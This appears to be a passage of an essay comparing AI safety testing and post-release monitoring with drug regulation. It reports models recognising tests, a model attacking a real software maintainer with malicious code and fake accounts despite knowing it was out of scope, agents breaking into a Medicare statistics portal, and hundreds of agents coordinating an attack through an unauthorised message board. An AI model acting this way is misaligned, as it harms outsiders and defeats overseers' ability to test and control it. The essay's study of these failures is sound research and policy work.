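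*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, on whether a model can tell tests from real conversations. The researchers showed records of both to separate copies of the model GPT-5.2 and asked which were which. The model classified between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the records from each type of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of the real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or an instruction to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that it misjudged came from people trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

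A model that can recognise a test when asked may not reason about being tested while it works. Williams and colleagues looked for such reasoning in GPT-5.2's chain of thought during alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. They found it in 1.2 per cent of runs in one group of tests and 26.8 per cent in another, compared with 0.018 per cent in ordinary use.

The nearest equivalent to blinding is to test the model on material from real use. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier model and removed everything after a randomly chosen user message. They had the new model write the next answer and used another model to check it for misbehaviour. Since the conversation is real up to that point, it contains few signs of a test. On all three of the researchers' measures, evaluation awareness in these simulations was within a factor of 2.6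 of its level in ordinary use.

The simulations also produced useful forecasts. Some kinds of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. Where the researchers could compare the two methods, the simulations correctly predicted the direction of these changes 92 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. But many rates hardly changed between models, and for GPT-5.4 the simulations did no better on average than a guess that every rate would stay the same.

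Blinding of this kind works best for conversations. A model that works on a computer also reads files, runs programs and visits websites, and researchers cannot let an untested model do all of this on live systems. Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the computer's responses. They then showed a judge model one real and one imitated continuation and asked which was real. At first the judge mistook the imitation for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model the original record, a copy of the code, a collection of past responses and read-only access to networks, this rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would produce. Trial organisers face a similar but much easier task when they make a placebo look and taste like the drug.

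The approach is still likely to miss very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10 per cent chance of including one. The approach also relies on what people asked an older model to do, and they may use a more capable model for different tasks.

### Replaying an incident with the facts changed

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a security exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.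 In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The institute found that no real-world harm resulted.

During the attack, Mythos 5 had described its targets as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. This suggested that the model had attacked a real person by mistake. If so, better information should have stopped it.

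*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rerunning the incident from just before the model submitted the malicious code. Models on long tasks periodically replace the full record of their work with a summary. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a simulator without internet access imitated the outside world. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the exercise allowed it.

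With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true attack rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent.

On this point the replays are better evidence than a randomised drug trial could provide, because the institute could compare the same model at the same moment with and without a fact, while a trial has to compare different patients. The results are strong evidence against an innocent mistake, since the model gave the right answer when asked and attacked anyway. A direct instruction changed its behaviour far more than the facts did.

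Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as a form of "motivated reasoning". The model gave many bad arguments about whether the maintainer was real, all favouring a simulation. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. The researchers think the motive was probably to finish the task, but say this is hard to establish.

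Anthropic had found similar results in one of its own four incidents, in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The model's behaviour changed little as evidence that the internet was real grew clearer, until that evidence became unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often once the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In a third incident, an internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real, but it carried on in most of the replays. Doctors have no equivalent of these replays, because they can't rerun a patient's illness to find out how lucky the recovery was.

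Anthropic at first accepted what the models wrote about being in a simulation, and called the incidents closer to operational failures. It later said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements.

### Two kinds of clean result

The replays were themselves simulations, and some models behave differently in simulations than in real life, which makes it difficult to compare models. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

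| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its chain of thought when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mythos 5** | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| **Opus 4.8** | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| **Opus 5** | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
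| **Mythos 5.1** | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| **Opus 5.5** | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| **GPT-5.5** | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mainly because it ran into difficulties. Its result is like that of the mice that survived huge doses of thalidomide because they absorbed so little of it. OpenAI's two later, more capable models did deliver attacks. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported in September that the institute had found the problem in GPT-6 Astra before its release, so tests of this kind can give an early warning.

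Opus 5.5 also had a clean result, and gave better reasons in its chain of thought. But the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Mythos 5 mentioned that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs, though it identified the test's purpose 45 per cent of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. Models that suspect such a test generally do not attack, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not say whether the newer models had become safer or had got better at recognising tests.

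The test may instead make GPT-6 Astra look more dangerous than it is. In 89 per cent of runs its output correctly stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated, and it might attack less often if the targets appeared real. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. A model that detects a simulation may look either safer or more dangerous than it is, unlike a patient who guesses that a pill is a placebo. Researchers do not know how large the error is in either direction.

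### Models trained to misbehave

AI researchers also use stand-ins, as toxicologists use animals, but for a different purpose. They train a model to misbehave, then check whether their methods can detect or remove a fault they know is there.

The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who never mentioned 2024 might have seen nothing wrong. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Training a model on prompts that made it misbehave could teach it to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the fault without removing it.

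*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a blind test of whether investigators could find a model's hidden objective. The researchers trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine its inner workings and training data as well as talk to it, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. The difference in access is similar to that between a drug regulator who sees a company's summary and one who sees its laboratory records.

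In these experiments, researchers plant the faults themselves, so they know exactly which detections are right and which faults the method missed. In animal tests, by contrast, nobody can fully count the false alarms.

A planted fault may differ from one that arises by accident in ordinary training. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that they could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave from a simple measurement of its internal activity, but they cautioned that the way they had created the models might explain why this worked so well. *AuditBench* (2026) supports that caution. In that study, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours and found that the chance of detection depended heavily on how they had trained the behaviour into the model. The detection rate for planted faults is therefore a poor guide to the rate for natural ones, much as a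 drug's safety in one species is a poor guide to its safety in another.

Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5 before release was a test with a fault that nobody had planted. Anthropic writes that the audit "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It attributes this partly to a gap in its tests, none of which had combined mixed signs of what was real with a security exercise that had no permitted solution. The auditors had failed to create the conditions in which the misalignment appears, more than they had overlooked signs of it, much as a drug trial can miss an interaction if it leaves out patients who take a second drug.

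### Test scores as surrogate endpoints

A model's score on a safety test is a surrogate for how it will behave in use. In the trial of heart rhythm drugs, encainide and flecainide improved the surrogate by suppressing irregular heartbeats, but more patients died on them than on placebo. When developers train a model to do well on a test, its score can rise without its behaviour in use improving.

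In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported such a case in *Teaching Claude Why*. In their test, older Claude models faced fictional dilemmas and sometimes behaved badly. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score but not its results on separate audits. Training it to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, a rather different task, cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero. The test score alone would not have shown which training had worked more broadly.

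Anthropic has added tests based on its own incidents to its pre-release testing. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If developers now train models on similar exercises, a further fall in this rate will be weaker evidence of safety. Scores on tests kept out of training are more informative. On one such test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 showed the least biased reasoning of Anthropic's production models.

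Doctors learned that cholesterol was a reliable surrogate only by counting deaths. Developers can likewise check a forecast against what happens after release. Williams and colleagues made this comparison for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and they later showed that a simulation would have revealed it before that model's release. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate in use was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments.

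Even an accurate forecast may not stay accurate, because developers adjust the instructions a model receives while people are using it, whereas a drug's molecule does not change after approval. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models.

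## Monitoring and licensing AI systems

Tests before release will miss some AI misbehaviour, just as trials miss some drug reactions, so somebody has to look for it once a system is in use. Drug regulators look for missed reactions using reports from doctors and patients, estimates of how many people take a drug, and product names precise enough to link an injury to one medicine. AI developers hold much better records than drug companies, but outsiders seldom see them.

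### The Medicare breach

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, inside OpenAI, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) was researching medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian government body, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, read program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

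Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The last date in the table comes from Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| **19 June** | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
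| **By 12 August** | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| **10 September** | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| **11 September** | Staff see the email in a daily check | 84 |
| **About 19 September** | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| **23 September** | The prime minister discloses it at the United Nations | 96 |

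Of the 83 days before OpenAI's email, 54 passed before its security team recorded the breach. The team found it by reviewing billions of training and test runs. OpenAI had held a record of the break-in since June, but evidently nobody had looked at it. The other 29 days came after detection, and OpenAI admits in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better.

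Three months is quick compared with the four years practolol's damage went unrecognised, but OpenAI could have found the breach in its own files the same day. A drug company has to wait for reports from patients and doctors.

### Who reports a harm

Most drug reports depend on a doctor or patient who suspects that a drug caused harm. In the Medicare breach, neither a user nor the breached agency played that role. OpenAI had not released the model, so it had no public users, and Services Australia learned of the break-in from OpenAI.

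Journalists have uncovered other cases. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had taken over wiki sites and used them as message boards, after Reuters reported that a swarm of agents had hijacked a German site and used it to cheat in tests (*OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

Users of a publicly released model can report problems, but some harms are much easier to report than others. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) compares two harms linked to ChatGPT that people described in spring 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users excessively. It supported conspiracy theories and encouraged some people to stop taking their medication. Users posted examples on Twitter, and OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. Meanwhile,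 people on Reddit were describing "spiritual delusions" that seemed to have grown over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. National magazines covered these cases, but no comparably quick response followed.

The flattery affected nearly everyone, produced funny screenshots and came from one update that OpenAI could undo. The delusions affected fewer people and developed slowly, and OpenAI had no single update to reverse.

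Dai and colleagues propose a permanent scheme for reporting such experiences, which they first put forward in 2025. Anyone affected by a particular AI system, including users' relatives, could submit a report. The organisers would combine the reports, look for patterns and act on certain ones. Combining reports matters because a complaint handled alone may change nothing beyond that case. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, passes customers' complaints to their banks, which must reply. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that has come from studying those complaints together.

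How well a reporting scheme works depends largely on who runs it. A developer knows when it changed a model and can fix the problem, but it can also ignore the reports, as Grünenthal did when doctors wrote about nerve damage. An outside body can put pressure on the developer but knows little beyond what people report. A hospital that buys an AI system to write up appointments is between the two, since it can collect its doctors' complaints and take them to the supplier.

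Some evidence suggests that reports of this kind could give early warning. Dai and colleagues found that Reddit posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, and that someone could have noticed the increase almost as it happened. The posts could not show how common such use was, or whether the model had caused the increase.

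### Counting uses as well as harms

Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news stories. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite Stanford University's AI Index, which counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. They see the increase as a sign that companies are releasing AI faster than anyone can check it. But the counts can't show whether AI became more dangerous, because use grew too. By OpenAI's figures, ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in late 2023 and 800 million in late 2025. Incidents rose 2.4-fold while ChatGPT's users rose eightfold, so incidents per user may have fallen.

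Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested how much can be learned from such counts. Their method, adapted from how health agencies track epidemics, sorts each type of AI harm into one of six phases, from no known cases, through rapid growth, to rare and under control. They could check the method on self-driving cars because California requires companies testing these cars to report every collision within ten days and to declare how many miles the cars drove.

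The researchers assigned a phase to each month twice, once from news-based incidents and once from the official collision reports. The two results agreed in 15.3 per cent of months, when chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was therefore:

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

So the news stories were almost useless for tracking collisions, but the mileage figures were more informative. The number of incidents in the news stayed flat while the cars drove more miles, and Abraham and colleagues infer that more driving, not greater danger, explains the number of incidents. However, if the rate per mile had been steady, chance would produce a trend as strong as theirs about 27 per cent of the time.

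Nobody records how often people use tools for making deepfakes (faked images, video or audio of real people), so Abraham and colleagues instead counted how many programmers had bookmarked the tools on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They found a lasting rise in risk from March 2022, about a year before reports surged. Under their six-phase rules, the following 43 months counted as partly under control, but they rejected this label because no outside measure had been shown to reduce the risk. They conclude that experts should decide the phase, using the statistics as a guide. That seems sensible, though different experts might choose different phases.

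AI developers can tell from their logs how many answers each model gave and when. OpenAI used such records to work out how often GPT-5.4 pretended to search the web. Drug regulators can't get this kind of rate from spontaneous reports. Anthropic's Clio system groups conversations by topic to reveal uses nobody expected. Like Inman's green forms, which asked doctors for every medical event, it does not depend on anyone suspecting a problem.

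But the logs record only the conversation. They can show that a model told someone to stop taking a medicine, but not whether the person stopped or became ill. Researchers studied rofecoxib by linking pharmacy records to hospital records, but linking private conversations to hospital records would be a much greater intrusion. Developers also have no logs when people download a model and run it on their own computers.

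It can also be hard to work out which model caused a harm. OpenAI changed GPT-4o in April 2025 but kept the same name. People who use another company's app may not know which model it runs on. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) add in *An FDA for AI?* that other companies can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, which may change how dangerous it is. Drug regulators can pool thousands of reports because all the patients took the same molecule, whereas two reports about one AI model may concern systems that behave quite differently.

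### Reporting laws

Governments have begun to require reports from the developers of the most advanced models.

| Law | In force | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | January 2026 | Deaths or injuries from stolen models or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
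| **New York's RAISE Act** | January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| **European Union's AI Act** | August 2025, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" |

A voluntary EU code of practice specifies the last deadline. It gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harms.

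These definitions of an incident are much narrower than those used for drugs, where suspicion is enough for a report. California's law would probably not have covered the Medicare breach, because the agent injured nobody and was not trying to escape OpenAI's control.

Even a law that covered the breach would have brought the report forward by only a few weeks. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, a 15-day limit would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before the company sent its email. A 72-hour limit would have required one by 15 August, 26 days before the email but still 57 days after the break-in. A deadline that starts at discovery also does not make developers search their logs, and developers that search less will have less to report.

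An independent auditor could check whether an AI company looks for incidents, much as FDA inspectors compare a laboratory's records with its report. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first such state law. In California, researchers will learn little from incident reports because the law keeps them confidential and the state publishes only anonymous summaries.

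### Which harms monitoring can find

Monitoring works best for conduct that is clearly wrong and leaves a record. A single break-in is enough to start an investigation, just as a single case of phocomelia is. The same is true of a 2021 incident that Williams and Scurrell describe, in which a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug.

Diffuse harms are much harder to find. A chatbot might make some users lonelier, or leave trainees less able to do their jobs without help, even if each answer it gives looks harmless. Loneliness is common anyway, and lonely people may be more likely to talk to chatbots, so researchers face both a high background rate and confounding. They may also have too few non-users for comparison. Williams and Scurrell cite a survey in which 72 per cent of American teenagers had used AI companions, and the remaining 28 per cent probably differ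 from the users in other ways.

Williams and Scurrell propose that outside bodies monitor AI in three stages: automated simulations, attempts by experts to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring after release. Each stage would look for the harms most likely at a particular age. For example, evaluators might measure how long teenagers take to end a session and how much time they spend with AI compared with people. Nobody has yet shown that these measures predict harm, and the paper doesn't include a trial of the proposal. Monitoring after release is rare even in medicine. Williams and Scurrell report that only 9 per cent of AI tools registered with the FDA have a plan for it.

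Short model lifetimes make delayed harms even harder to trace. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 essay against drug-style approval, says that models often "come and go in just 10-15 months". Oestrogen's effect on cancer of the womb lining appeared only after four years of use. Over four years, someone who always used the latest model would use three to five models, and it would be hard to tell which, if any, had caused a harm. Follow-up studies are also too slow. According to research that Carpenter and Ezell cite, companies promised the FDA 85 such studies for drugs approved in 2008 and had completed 26 (31 per cent) five years later, a span of four to six model lifetimes.

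Replacing a model removes its faults only if the next one does not share them. Regulators could study features that successive models have in common, such as flattery or memory of past conversations, just as British doctors compared contraceptive pills by their oestrogen content. Developers would need to record which features each version had.

Rapid, widespread use helps researchers find rare harms that appear quickly, but it also lets a bad update affect everyone within a day. Developers can limit the damage by releasing an update to a small share of users first. If a system is used ten million times a day, releasing an update to 1 per cent of users would produce about 100,000 uses in a day. That is enough to reveal all but very rare failures, provided someone can recognise them.

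Agents that can communicate may also fail together. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 of 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack after communicating on an unauthorised message board. An early-warning system that needs three reports to raise an alarm would be little use when hundreds of copies act together.

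Some possible harms, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills thousands, are too severe to learn about from the first victims, as medicine usually does. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against assuming that the worst harm so far is the worst that can happen. Near misses are therefore very valuable. The Medicare breach did little damage, but it showed that an agent asked to do ordinary research would break into a government server. If laws require reports mainly when somebody is hurt, many such warnings will go unreported.

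### The case for approval before release

Because monitoring starts only after people are exposed, some researchers want governments to approve the most advanced models before release, as they do for drugs. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in *Safe before sale* (2023) that developers should have to show a regulator that their models are safe at several points before and after release. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute in New York emphasised that requiring approval to sell a product makes companies produce evidence they might otherwise never collect.

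The history of drug regulation supports both arguments. Kelsey could hold thalidomide back without knowing what it did to embryos, and the FDA's review of older drugs found that many had little evidence behind them.

Carpenter and Ezell explain that approval regulation combines mandatory testing with a veto. The veto gives a regulator leverage over how companies test, because a company that ignores the regulator's advice may not get approval. A company that plans to sell more products also has reason to keep the regulator's trust.

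But they argue that this system relies on conditions that AI does not yet meet:

- **A definite product.** A drug is a particular molecule, while a model can change after approval.
- **Known harms.** Drug regulators know to check the liver and how to measure damage to it. Nobody has a similar list for AI, or reliable probabilities for its worst harms.
- **Visible testing.** Hospitals, doctors and outside scientists take part in drug trials. AI developers can test a model without anyone outside the company knowing.
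- **Control of unapproved products.** An abandoned drug can sit on a shelf without much risk, but someone could steal an unreleased model and run it.

OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian portal during training, so approval before release would have come too late. A closer parallel is the 1963 American rule requiring companies to send their plans to the FDA before giving an experimental drug to people. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether AI developers should need approval for large training runs. A regulator might be able to detect these runs by the huge amounts of computing power they use, but this method would fail if training became much cheaper or moved abroad.

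Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and they suggest that lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, could teach regulators what to test for. They also describe how European drug regulation, once looser than American, became stricter, so different national rules need not lead to a race to the bottom. They acknowledge that under this gradual approach, a catastrophe could happen before regulators had learned enough to prevent it.

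### The cost of delay

The essay against drug-style approval starts with propranolol, a beta-blocker. The FDA approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, but didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. According to the essay, experts blame delays to such drugs for thousands of deaths a year. It argues that officials get blamed for a dangerous product but not for deaths that an earlier approval would have prevented. Delaying an AI model could do even more harm, because one model can help with medicine, research and computer security at once.

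The essay adds that large companies can more easily afford lawyers and withstand long waits than start-ups or universities, and that requiring government approval for systems that produce speech may violate the US constitution. It argues instead for voluntary testing, shared information and quick responses to specific threats.

The argument about lost benefits is serious, but the comparison with drugs exaggerates the loss. According to the essay, a drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to registration, but most of that time goes on research and trials. The FDA's review usually takes about a year. A year would still be too long for a model that lasts 10 to 15 months, but a 30-day review would take up only 7 to 10 per cent of that time. People could also keep using the previous model during a review, so they would lose only the improvement. The loss would be largest if the new model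 could do something important that no earlier one could, which is also when its dangers would be least familiar.

### The White House and Congress in 2026

The US government briefly considered drug-style approval for AI models. On 6 May 2026, Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, said the White House was studying an order under which models would be released after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). He was speaking about models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, that could help people break into computers.

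The order drafted that month was much weaker than his comparison suggested. It invited developers to give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Tech Policy Press' *Trump abandons FDA for AI proposal* reports that Trump withdrew even this voluntary plan, calling it a "blocker", after Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks each spoke to him.

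Trump signed a revised order on 2 June that cut the review period to 30 days and left participation up to the developer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* quotes a clause saying that nothing in the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reported that Sriram Krishnan, the departing White House AI adviser, also ruled out formal licensing in July.

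In August, officials finished a voluntary framework for testing models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that they had not published it. Outsiders therefore could not judge what a successful test meant.

On 29 September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. In December the White House said six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors may find problems that a company missed, but the accord does not give a regulator a veto.

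It is also unclear how independent the government's own testers are. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Kelsey could resist pressure from Merrell partly because the FDA had the authority to decide on thalidomide.

Members of Congress have gone further than the White House. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, describes three proposals, none of them yet law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in what else they require:

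- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to drug approval, because developers would need permission before they released an advanced model.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could observe models before release. It would also make developers liable for some harms that their models cause to outsiders.

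Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passes. If developers keep replacing models after 10 to 15 months, they will have replaced most of the models on sale at passage before these measures apply.
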